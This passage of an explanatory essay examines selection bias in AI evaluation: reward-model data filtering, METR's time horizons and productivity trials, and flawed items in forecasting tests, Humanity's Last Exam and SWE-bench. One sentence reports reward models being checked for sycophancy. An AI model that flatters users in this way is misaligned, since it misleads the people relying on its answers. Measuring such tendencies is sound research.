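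Filtering by the size of the difference can also create the kind of correlation that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn about. This is another case of Berkson's effect, with the size of the difference as the collider. Suppose answers differ in accuracy and friendliness, people value both equally, and the more accurate answer is also the friendlier one in half of the pairs. The difference is large in those pairs, but the two qualities cancel out in the other half, so the filter removes that half. The more accurate answer is then friendlier in every remaining pair, and training a reward model on these pairs can't separate a preference for accuracy from a preference for friendliness.

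Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much such a correlation can reduce a reward model's accuracy. They used answers with separate scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the true reward as a weighted sum of the two. A reward model trained on data in which the scores were uncorrelated was right on 64.5% of test pairs in which they were negatively correlated, but one trained with a correlation of 0.9 was right on only 57.8%. On pairs like those in the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so testing on such pairs would hardly have revealed the problem.

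The two groups had different goals. Lin and colleagues wanted a system whose answers usually win, and had GPT-4 judge those answers on the kinds of prompts found in the training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar wanted a reward model that still predicts people's choices when the usual combinations of prompts, qualities and aims no longer hold. A filter could help with the first goal but hurt the second. Lin and colleagues also checked their filtered reward models for sycophancy and other risky tendencies. They found slightly less of these overall than in models trained on random subsets, but the results varied considerably with the amount of data.

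Agreement is also poor evidence of quality if all the annotators share a bias, such as a liking for long answers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a developer can recover the qualities that all annotators care about if the annotators' other preferences differ enough. Because the method relies on these differences, it could not distinguish a bias that all annotators share from a real preference. A developer who keeps only unanimous votes discards much of the evidence of those differences.

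## Human completion times and productivity trials as measures of AI

One of the most influential human baselines for AI is the time people need to complete a task. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, proposed this measure in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A system's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The system usually works several times faster than they do. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. These figures depend on human completion times that METR takes only from people who succeeded.

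### From working times to a time horizon

METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single steps that take a person a second or so, and the longest takes 30 hours. For the longer tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to work in the same environment as the AI systems. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts (for two times, the square root of their product). One very slow person raises this mean less than they would raise an ordinary average. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would make the lengths about 25% greater.

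Each AI system attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)]),

where t is the task's length, h is the system's horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the formula gives 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average β on these tasks at roughly 0.6. A system with a one-hour horizon would then have a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task, a 65% chance on a half-hour task and an 80% chance on a 12-minute task.

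Only the ratio of h to t matters in this formula. If METR recorded every task at half its true length, it would report half the true horizon for every system. The doubling time would stay the same, because every horizon would be wrong by the same factor.

A few machine-learning research problems have no clear finish point, because people can always improve their result. METR sets the length of these problems at eight hours. An AI system succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours. This avoids the success filter but introduces a survival filter, since people who stopped before seven hours don't affect the average. If they stopped because they were doing badly, the threshold for the AI systems is too high.

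### The attempts that METR leaves out

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 454 attempts at the longer tasks, so the 286 successes mentioned earlier give a success rate of 63%. Elsewhere it reports 558 attempts, which would make the rate 51%. On the shortest tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded.

METR left out the failures partly because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems. It encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not complete in a reasonable time. It also paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, so people who were stuck or slow had less to gain by continuing. Reviewers of the attempts saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities.

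METR acknowledges that counting only successful attempts shortens the measured task lengths and so understates what AI systems can do. The effect is greatest on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. The length of such a task comes from a minority of the people who tried it, who may have been unusually quick or well suited to it. If nobody succeeded, a researcher estimated the length.

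METR also fitted the same curve to the human attempts and got a human horizon of about 1.5 hours, where it would have expected about eight. The curve counts a person who quits a feasible task as a failure, which lowers the horizon. The filter lowers it further, because a task that would take most people three hours counts as a 1.5-hour task if only the quickest people finish it. The low human horizon is therefore not good evidence that o3 had already overtaken the professionals.

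METR also filtered the shortest tasks by how people did on them. It wrote 71 and dropped five that more than one person had failed. That is reasonable if the questions were faulty, but it also guarantees that people do well on the remaining 66.

### One task, four possible lengths

Suppose four people attempt a task. Two succeed, after one hour and two hours, and the others give up after four and six hours. METR would record a task length of √(1 × 2), or about 1.4 hours.

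Another approach treats the two failures as censored at four and six hours, and assumes those people would have finished eventually. The simplest such model is exponential, which gives anyone still working the same chance of finishing in each hour. The four people worked for 13 hours in total and two finished, which is one completion per 6.5 hours of work. The median time to finish is then 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 hours.

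| Treatment of the two failures | Length of the task |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.4 hours |
| Divide the successful time by the success rate | 2.8 hours |
| Treat them as censored, log-normal model | 4.2 hours |
| Treat them as censored, exponential model | 4.5 hours |

An AI system that completes half the tasks like this one could therefore have a horizon of 1.4 hours or more than three times that. The models that account for censoring depend heavily on their assumptions. Without those assumptions, the data show only that half of the people had finished after two hours, not when the rest would have finished.

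METR agrees that treating failures as censored would raise its estimates of task length, but it doubts that a failure after X hours means the task takes longer than X. The censored models assume that people who quit had the same prospects of finishing as people who had worked just as long and carried on. If the two quitters lacked the right expertise, 1.4 hours may be a fair estimate for a qualified person. If they were qualified but stuck, even 4.5 hours may be too short, because people who are stuck are further from finishing than others who have worked just as long.

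METR has corrected for human failures on other benchmarks. In OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, people succeeded on 72% of the tasks, so METR divided their times by 0.72. It did not do this for its own tasks, because many of the human failures on them had causes that don't apply to AI systems. The same correction would multiply the length of a task with a 40% success rate by 2.5.

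METR could narrow this range using the recordings it already has of people's screens and voices as they worked. Reviewers could use these to try to establish why each person stopped. They could then discard attempts that ended because the computer broke or the person had the wrong expertise, and treat attempts as censored if a capable person ran out of time.

### Errors in the other direction

Some features of METR's method make tasks look longer. The people it hires usually know nothing about a project before they start, whereas an employee may have worked on it for years. METR tested this with problems from its own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, even though some of the contractors' solutions were incomplete. For example, a maintainer solved one problem in five minutes, while a contractor spent 81 minutes on it.

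AI systems' success rates on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon is therefore best understood as two hours of work by a capable newcomer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would take. But the success filter also makes them underestimate how long a newcomer would take. These errors don't simply cancel out, because one concerns experts and the other concerns newcomers.

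The filter affects the growth rate less than it affects the horizons. Suppose it leaves one-minute tasks unchanged but halves the measured length of eight-hour tasks, with a gradual change in between. The range from one minute to eight hours spans 8.9 doublings as measured but 9.9 after correction, so the doubling time would fall from 207 days to about 186.

Recent growth is harder to judge because it has occurred on long tasks. If the filter only affects tasks longer than an hour, and tasks measured at eight hours really take 16, a system that seems to have gone from one hour to eight has really gone from one hour to 16, which is four doublings instead of three. METR mentions a related concern from Tom Cunningham, who works there. Most of the longer tasks have no human times, so a consistent error in estimating their lengths could give a wrong impression of how much progress sped up in 2025.

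### What the 2026 reanalyses changed

As of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured, at about 12 hours. In a reanalysis using about 230 tasks, METR tested how much such figures depended on statistical choices.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use another plausible curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Use only unpublished tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, similar for most others |
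| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | About 30% lower for leading models, but possibly 0 to 60% |

The choice of curve can make an AI's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. When the analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised its predicted success on very long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

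Human times vary a lot, so measured task lengths are noisy. The reanalysis found that about 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include some whose lengths were overestimated by chance. This is also a selection effect, and it makes the best AI systems look better than they are.

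Most of these changes lower the horizon. Correcting for human failures would raise it, but the reanalysis lists that among the changes it did not attempt. The correction could be large. If only half the people succeeded on the relevant tasks, dividing by the success rate would double the task lengths, and a 30% reduction for noise would still leave them 40% longer than before. This calculation shows that the reductions in the table cover only part of the problem, but not that the published horizons are too low, because METR's reasons for distrusting the failures apply here too.

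METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty either, because METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the AI systems' attempts, while treating the recorded human times as correct. Even so, the interval for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 was wide, running from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes around an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaces METR's straight-line relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. On the fitted curve, difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This method predicted AI systems' results better than METR's did, mostly for systems with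 horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

They do not challenge the exponential growth, and they take the human times as given. But they report that for 29% of the 228 tasks, the length is an expert's estimate, because METR either had no human times or judged them invalid, for example because too few people had succeeded. In the original set, researchers had estimated only 21 of 169 lengths, or 12%.

The success filter can also affect estimated task lengths. METR's researchers based their estimates for the original set partly on similar tasks that people had completed. If the times for those tasks are too short, the estimates may be too short as well.

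Some conclusions also change with the source of the completion times. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, asked whether an AI system's risk of failure per minute of human work rises during a task. Across all the tasks in METR's larger set, the results for nine of ten leading models ruled out a constant risk and pointed to a rising one. This was true of none of the ten when the analysis included only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

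Using fewer tasks makes any result less certain, which may explain part of the change. But the typical estimate across all the models also moved closer to a constant risk, and closer still when Zhao used only tasks with estimated times. These analyses depend on several assumptions that the data can't test, including that each task behaves like a longer or shorter version of the others. Zhao considers two possible explanations, differences between the tasks and errors in the human times, but doesn't settle on either.

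### Tasks too long to time

Most of the tasks with human completion times have since become too easy for AI systems. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably still could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model had made poor choices on a more open-ended task.

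METR published new measurements in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Progress on some abilities remained exponential, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

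Having experts estimate how long a very long task would take avoids paying someone for months of work they may never finish. But it makes the horizon depend more on the experts' judgement, which researchers can check only on tasks that somebody has completed.

### The late-2025 productivity trial

A time horizon measures what AI systems can do alone. METR has also run randomised trials of how AI affects the speed of people's work. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

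METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. Developers described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. The developers recorded how long each task took.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
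|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, the ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results from the second trial suggest that AI saved time but are also compatible with no effect. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI.

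Some developers declined to take part at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

The share of withheld tasks is unknown. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld tasks, and each of them may have withheld only a few. METR believes that the selection affected a minority of both developers and tasks, but that the missing developers may include the heaviest users of AI.

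### Tasks withheld and tasks abandoned

Developers who withhold tasks do so before METR randomises, so the comparison between the submitted tasks is still fair, but the result applies only to tasks like those. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, so it would save 30% overall. If she submits all 60 of the first group but only ten of the second, a perfectly run trial would find an average saving of 17%, which is correct for those 70 tasks but too low for all 100.

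The damage is different when developers abandon tasks after randomisation. Some were less likely to complete a task if METR had assigned it to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. The remaining tasks in the two groups may then differ in difficulty as well as in the use of AI, because both affect whether a developer finishes:

AI allowed → task completed ← difficulty

Suppose METR assigns 100 tasks to each group, 50 small and 50 large. Without AI, a small task takes 2 hours and a large one takes 10, and AI cuts both times by 40%.

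| Large tasks abandoned without AI | Average time with AI | Average time without AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 hours | 6.0 hours | 40% less time |
| 25 of 50 | 3.6 hours | 4.7 hours | 23% less time |
| 40 of 50 | 3.6 hours | 3.3 hours | 8% more time |

In the last row, AI seems to slow people down even though it saves 40% of the time on every task. So abandoned tasks can make the result wrong even for the tasks developers submitted. METR's time horizon has a similar problem, because it is also missing people's slowest work, which makes them look faster than they are.

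An analyst can reduce the error by comparing tasks of similar expected length, but only if the abandoned tasks were not harder than expected. METR could also count every assigned task and report the share that developers completed within, say, five hours. Abandoned tasks would then count as not completed. However, this would also count against the group without AI when developers gave up only because they disliked the assignment.

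METR judged abandoned tasks to be a smaller problem than withheld ones. It thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers. This is plausible, because the missing work seems to be mostly tasks on which AI helps a lot. But a confidence interval that extends to 9% more time with AI does not rule out a slowdown, even on the submitted tasks.

The trial had other problems, though it is less clear which way they biased the results. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Some produced work of different quality with AI, such as more or fewer tests, so the times with and without AI were not always for equivalent work. The ten returning developers are also a selected group, so the change from +19% to −18% may partly reflect who came back.

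### An attempt to fill in the missing tasks

An outside analyst used METR's public data to estimate how much the selection might matter. Across the whole sample, AI reduced completion time by about 6%. The reduction was 12% for tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% for the rest. The developer who seemed to benefit most had an estimated reduction of 25%.

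The analyst then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones in the data that gained most, which raised the overall reduction to about 20%. This calculation has no confidence interval, and the analyst deliberately chose values that favoured AI. Half is also a high guess for the missing share, since it treats METR's survey figure as a share of tasks.

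The 20% is still not an upper limit, because the missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted. If a job takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it, AI reduces the time by 90%. If such jobs made up a third of all tasks and AI saved 6% on the others, the average reduction would be 34%. The public data don't show whether the share of such jobs is a third or a fiftieth.

### New designs for the trial

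METR proposes six ways forward, including shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse or drop out. Another proposal is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none, which would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks. But this design would give developers who want to use AI even more reason to refuse to join, and a trial of the same size would detect only larger effects.

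METR also plans to study records of how developers use AI, improve its questionnaires and continue testing AI systems on their own. These methods don't require anyone to work without AI, but they also don't provide a randomised comparison. The questionnaires rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, and such guesses were quite unreliable in METR's first trial.

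The remaining proposal is to give everyone the same task, so nobody can choose what to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot published on 30 November. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

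This design avoids several of the earlier problems. Nobody has to work without AI, which was the main reason people refused. METR also compares how far people have got after a given time, so the results of people who never reach a fixed goal can still count. But the pilot covers a single task and compares two AI models, so the 1.8 does not estimate how much faster people work with AI than without it.

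## Test questions kept or dropped because of their results

METR's success filter removes some people's attempts at a task but keeps the task. Other benchmark makers use results to choose which tasks to include. They may keep a question because the event it concerns has already been decided, because AI models got it wrong, or because a software project accepted somebody's solution.

### Forecasting questions that have already resolved

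The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, which can take years. Researchers who want faster results use backtesting. They give an AI system only the information available before a past date, then ask it about events after that date. They can score its forecasts immediately, but only on questions that already have an answer.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares using only questions that can already be graded to a visitor from 2035 asking whether people will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can grade the answer only if somebody has already found alien life, so the answer must be yes.

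Ordinary deadlines have the same effect. Suppose somebody writes 1,000 questions at the start of 2024, each asking whether a certain event will happen by the end of 2030. If each event has a 5% chance of happening in any year, about 302 will happen in time. A researcher who collects the resolved questions at the start of 2026 will find about 98, all answered yes, and will in effect have deleted the other 902, which are censored (not yet resolved). A system that always answers yes would score 100% on the collected questions but only about 30% on the full set.

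A question's inclusion in a test can also mean that its answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a test run in 2025 could include the question only because she had died.

They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for this reason. This has little effect on simple accuracy. A system that gets 70% of ordinary questions right and all of the early ones would score 71% on the first dataset and 73% on the second.

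Comparisons with people may be distorted more. Researchers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), where lower is better. A human crowd forecasting while the questions were open could not know which ones would resolve early. If the crowd gave these events a 10% chance, it scores 0.81 on each, while a system that has learned the pattern scores 0. That lowers the system's average relative to the crowd's by 0.03 if 3.8% of questions are like this, and by 0.08 if 10% are. For comparison, answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

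Paleka and colleagues do not prove that AI systems used such clues, or that published results would be worse without them. To use the clues, a system would have to know, or have learnt, that it was answering questions with known results.

Some researchers produce many more questions by having a language model write them from news articles after the event. But newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset made this way includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask that before the body was found. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective.

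They also trained a small language model from 2021 to guess the answers from the wording alone. It scored up to 80% on the dataset's four-option questions, where chance is 25%, but only 55% and 59% on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

Their remedy for early resolution is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. In the example above, the researcher would drop all the 2030 questions, including the 98 with answers, and use questions with deadlines before 2026. This leaves fewer questions, most of them short-term. The problem is getting worse because developers now train models on more recent data and replace them sooner, which shortens the period available for testing.

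### Questions kept because models failed them

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions made by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI with nearly 1,000 outside experts. Leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests, so those tests no longer measured progress well. The makers offered $500,000 in prizes for new questions and tried each submission on several leading models. They rejected questions that the models answered correctly, and they rejected multiple-choice questions unless the models did worse on average than random guessing. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

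A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the answer key is wrong, so this filter selects on a collider and collects wrong keys. Suppose 2% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models fail all of these and 10% of the sound ones. The makers then keep 20 questions with wrong keys and 98 sound ones, so 17% of the kept questions have wrong keys. In general,

share of wrong keys among kept questions = w / [w + (1 − w) × f],

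where w is the share of wrong keys among submissions and f is the share of sound questions that the models fail.

| Sound questions that the models fail | Wrong keys among submissions | Wrong keys among kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 17% |
| 2% | 2% | 51% |

Better models make the problem worse because the filter removes more of the sound questions, so questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of those that remain. The formula assumes that a model never agrees with a wrong key, but a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the question's author, and the filter then removes the question.

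### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for research, checked the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

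The makers responded by running their own check, which found an error rate of 18%, according to an update to the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. The filter could have produced a similar rate even if few submissions had wrong answer keys. About 19% of the 70,000 attempts got past the models, so if 3.3% of submissions had wrong keys and all of these got through, they would make up 18% of the questions sent to reviewers. This estimate is rough, since question writers could revise a question and try again, and the reviewers presumably caught some errors.

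A team at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions and published a corrected version in February 2026. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. In one question, the answer key traced a paralysed eye nerve to the wrong part of the brain. Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, not the answer key, so they don't affect scores.

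The table shows percentages of text-only questions answered correctly. The last two columns cover questions whose wording or answer the experts changed.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
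| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%.

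These gains may be somewhat too large, because the team used AI models' answers to help find suspicious questions and propose corrections, although experts made the final decisions. This method is less likely to catch a wrong answer key that matches the models' answers. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained slightly less than the average model.

### Tasks taken from merged code

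SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from problems that people had already fixed in 12 open-source software projects. These projects keep public records of reported problems and of the code changes that people propose to fix them, and maintainers merge the changes they accept. For each task, an AI system receives the problem report and the code as it was before the fix. It succeeds if its own fix passes the tests that came with the merged change and doesn't break anything that worked before.

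If a project's maintainers have merged a fix, the problem can be solved, and the fix's tests make scoring automatic. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that engineers screened by hand. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that only 5 to 10% of them were flawed, and gave as one reason that maintainers had merged every fix.

But this rule leaves out problems that nobody solved, proposals that maintainers turned down and changes that no test can check. Suppose 40 of a project's 100 reports led to a merged fix with usable tests. A system that can resolve 75% of those and 20% of the rest will score 75%, although it can resolve only 42% of all the reports. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a system would notice that a request is a bad idea.

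The tests can also be flawed, because developers write them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. For example, one merged change had fixed three problems, but the task described only one of them.

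The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI examined, all of which o3 often failed. Such tasks are more likely to have faulty tests, just as questions that models often fail are more likely to have wrong answer keys. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are faulty, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer but also come from projects' past changes. It later withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a pass rate of 80.3% means that at least a tenth of all tasks are both broken and passed. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

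### What maintainers would accept

The tests can therefore reject good work or accept bad work. To measure the second problem, METR had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 changes written by AI systems, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code, and failing to fix the problem.

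The adjustment is based on 47 of the original human fixes, which the maintainers reviewed in the same way. They accepted only 68% of these fixes, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68. On average, the share of tasks with an acceptable AI solution was 35 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24 points below it after.

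Ordinary human work would probably score below 68%, because these fixes had already passed one review. Proposals that maintainers rejected or people abandoned never entered the benchmark. People can also revise their work after a reviewer's comments, whereas the AI systems had one attempt. METR says it is not comparing AI with people on equal terms, and it expects better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for later models.

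METR found much less evidence that the tests reject good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes across 27 tasks and found valid solutions to only one of the tasks. This result may not conflict with OpenAI's audit, because the two groups asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged changes that had actually failed, and a failed change can be bad even when the test is faulty. With only 27 tasks, the true share of tasks with wrongly rejected solutions could also be anywhere from nearly zero to about 19%.

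### When rankings survive

Errors in a benchmark can change every score without changing the order. If 20% of the answer keys are wrong and no system matches them, systems that answer 60% and 50% of the questions correctly will score 48% and 40%. The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam raised the scores of all seven models in the table by 8 to 12 points and did not change their order, except to separate two that had tied. On the changed questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first.

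Rankings are least reliable when one of the ranked systems was used to choose the questions. Suppose two systems each get half of all questions right, and their errors are unrelated. On the questions the first system got wrong, it scores 0% and the second scores 50%. In practice, a model may get a question right by luck on a second attempt, which is one reason Humanity's Last Exam warns against reading much into small changes near zero.

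A flaw in a test can also help some systems more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, apparently because it had memorized the project's release notes. A model that wasn't trained on those notes would rank lower even if it were just as good at programming. Paleka and colleagues similarly argue that forecasting questions with obvious answers may not change how systems rank unless some systems exploit them more than others.

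How models rank may also depend on who judges the work. In METR's study, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially lower in quality than code from Anthropic's models.

Researchers sometimes discard tasks to make a ranking fairer. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 21 combinations of models and supporting software on a benchmark of 240 tasks. Many runs had ended abnormally, so they kept only the 89 tasks for which they had a run from every combination. This let them compare the combinations on nearly the same tasks, but success rates on those 89 may differ from the rates on all 240.

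### What an audit of items can find

The easiest way to audit a test is to start with the questions that nearly every model fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) took 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and checked by hand those that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys. The others were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the models had not seen.

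The models' answers help narrow the search for wrong answer keys. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes these answers for each question in Humanity's Last Exam, along with the share of systems that got it right. If strong models all give the same answer and the key has a different one, the key is worth rechecking. But models trained on similar data may share a misconception, so Zhai and colleagues treat agreement as a reason to consult an expert, not as proof that the key is wrong.

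Checking only the questions that models failed can't reveal tests that are too easy to pass. It also can't give the error rate of the whole benchmark, because that requires a random sample that includes questions the models got right. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro looked for weak tests as well as strict ones. Weak tests were the main fault that human engineers named most often in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents that OpenAI used.

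Even a perfect audit covers only the items in the benchmark. Engineers could check all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified without learning how an AI system handles a report that the maintainers closed without changing any code. To test that, they would have to find those reports in the projects' own records and decide what a good response would have been.

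## Methods for preventing and correcting selection bias

The least demanding remedy is to use existing records to imitate a target trial, the randomised trial that would answer the question. It requires only that the records be complete and have accurate times. Before looking at any outcomes, the analyst writes a protocol that states who is eligible, which courses of action to compare, when follow-up starts and what counts as the outcome. Here is how a protocol might look for two kinds of log.

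| Part of the protocol | Coding sessions | Driving demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a review help people finish? | Does close following cause crashes? |
| Eligible | Sessions still running, with no review so far | Moments when the vehicle ahead starts to brake |
| Courses of action | Review now, or no review now | Following closely, or at a distance |
| Treated as random among | Sessions with equal progress so far | Drivers with equal speed, road, weather and skill |
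| Time zero | The moment of the possible review | The moment the vehicle ahead starts to brake |
| Outcome | The session finishes | Contact within ten seconds |

Eligibility may depend only on information available at time zero. Selecting "clips in which the driver recovered" breaks this rule because the recovery happens later. If someone has already removed the clips that ended in crashes, choosing a better time zero won't restore them.

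In the earlier example of a useless review, every review took place at two hours. In a real log, reviews happen at different times, so no single time zero suits them all. Yang and colleagues describe a sequential approach that imitates a series of small trials. Suppose again that 1,000 sessions each need four hours and that 20% of those still running fail every hour. At one, two and three hours, a random quarter of the running sessions not yet reviewed get a review, which has no effect.

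| Comparison | Reviewed | Not reviewed | Reviewed sessions that finish | Other sessions that finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial at one hour | 200 | 600 | 51% | 51% |
| Trial at two hours | 120 | 360 | 64% | 64% |
| Trial at three hours | 72 | 216 | 80% | 80% |
| Whole log, by whether a review ever happened | 392 | 608 | 60% | 28% |

Each small trial correctly shows no effect, although reviews appear to double the completion rate in the log as a whole. A session can enter several trials, so the comparison groups include sessions that are reviewed later. The trials therefore compare sessions reviewed now with sessions not yet reviewed. To compare a review now with no review at all, an analyst can stop following each comparison session when its review begins, but must then adjust for whatever prompted that review.

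When an analyst can't avoid a survival requirement, a short one is better than a long one. Gonçalves and Suzuki show that the results move steadily towards those for the whole group as eligibility begins closer to time zero. For example, dropping sessions that fail in their first five minutes will usually bias the results less than dropping those that fail in their first hour.

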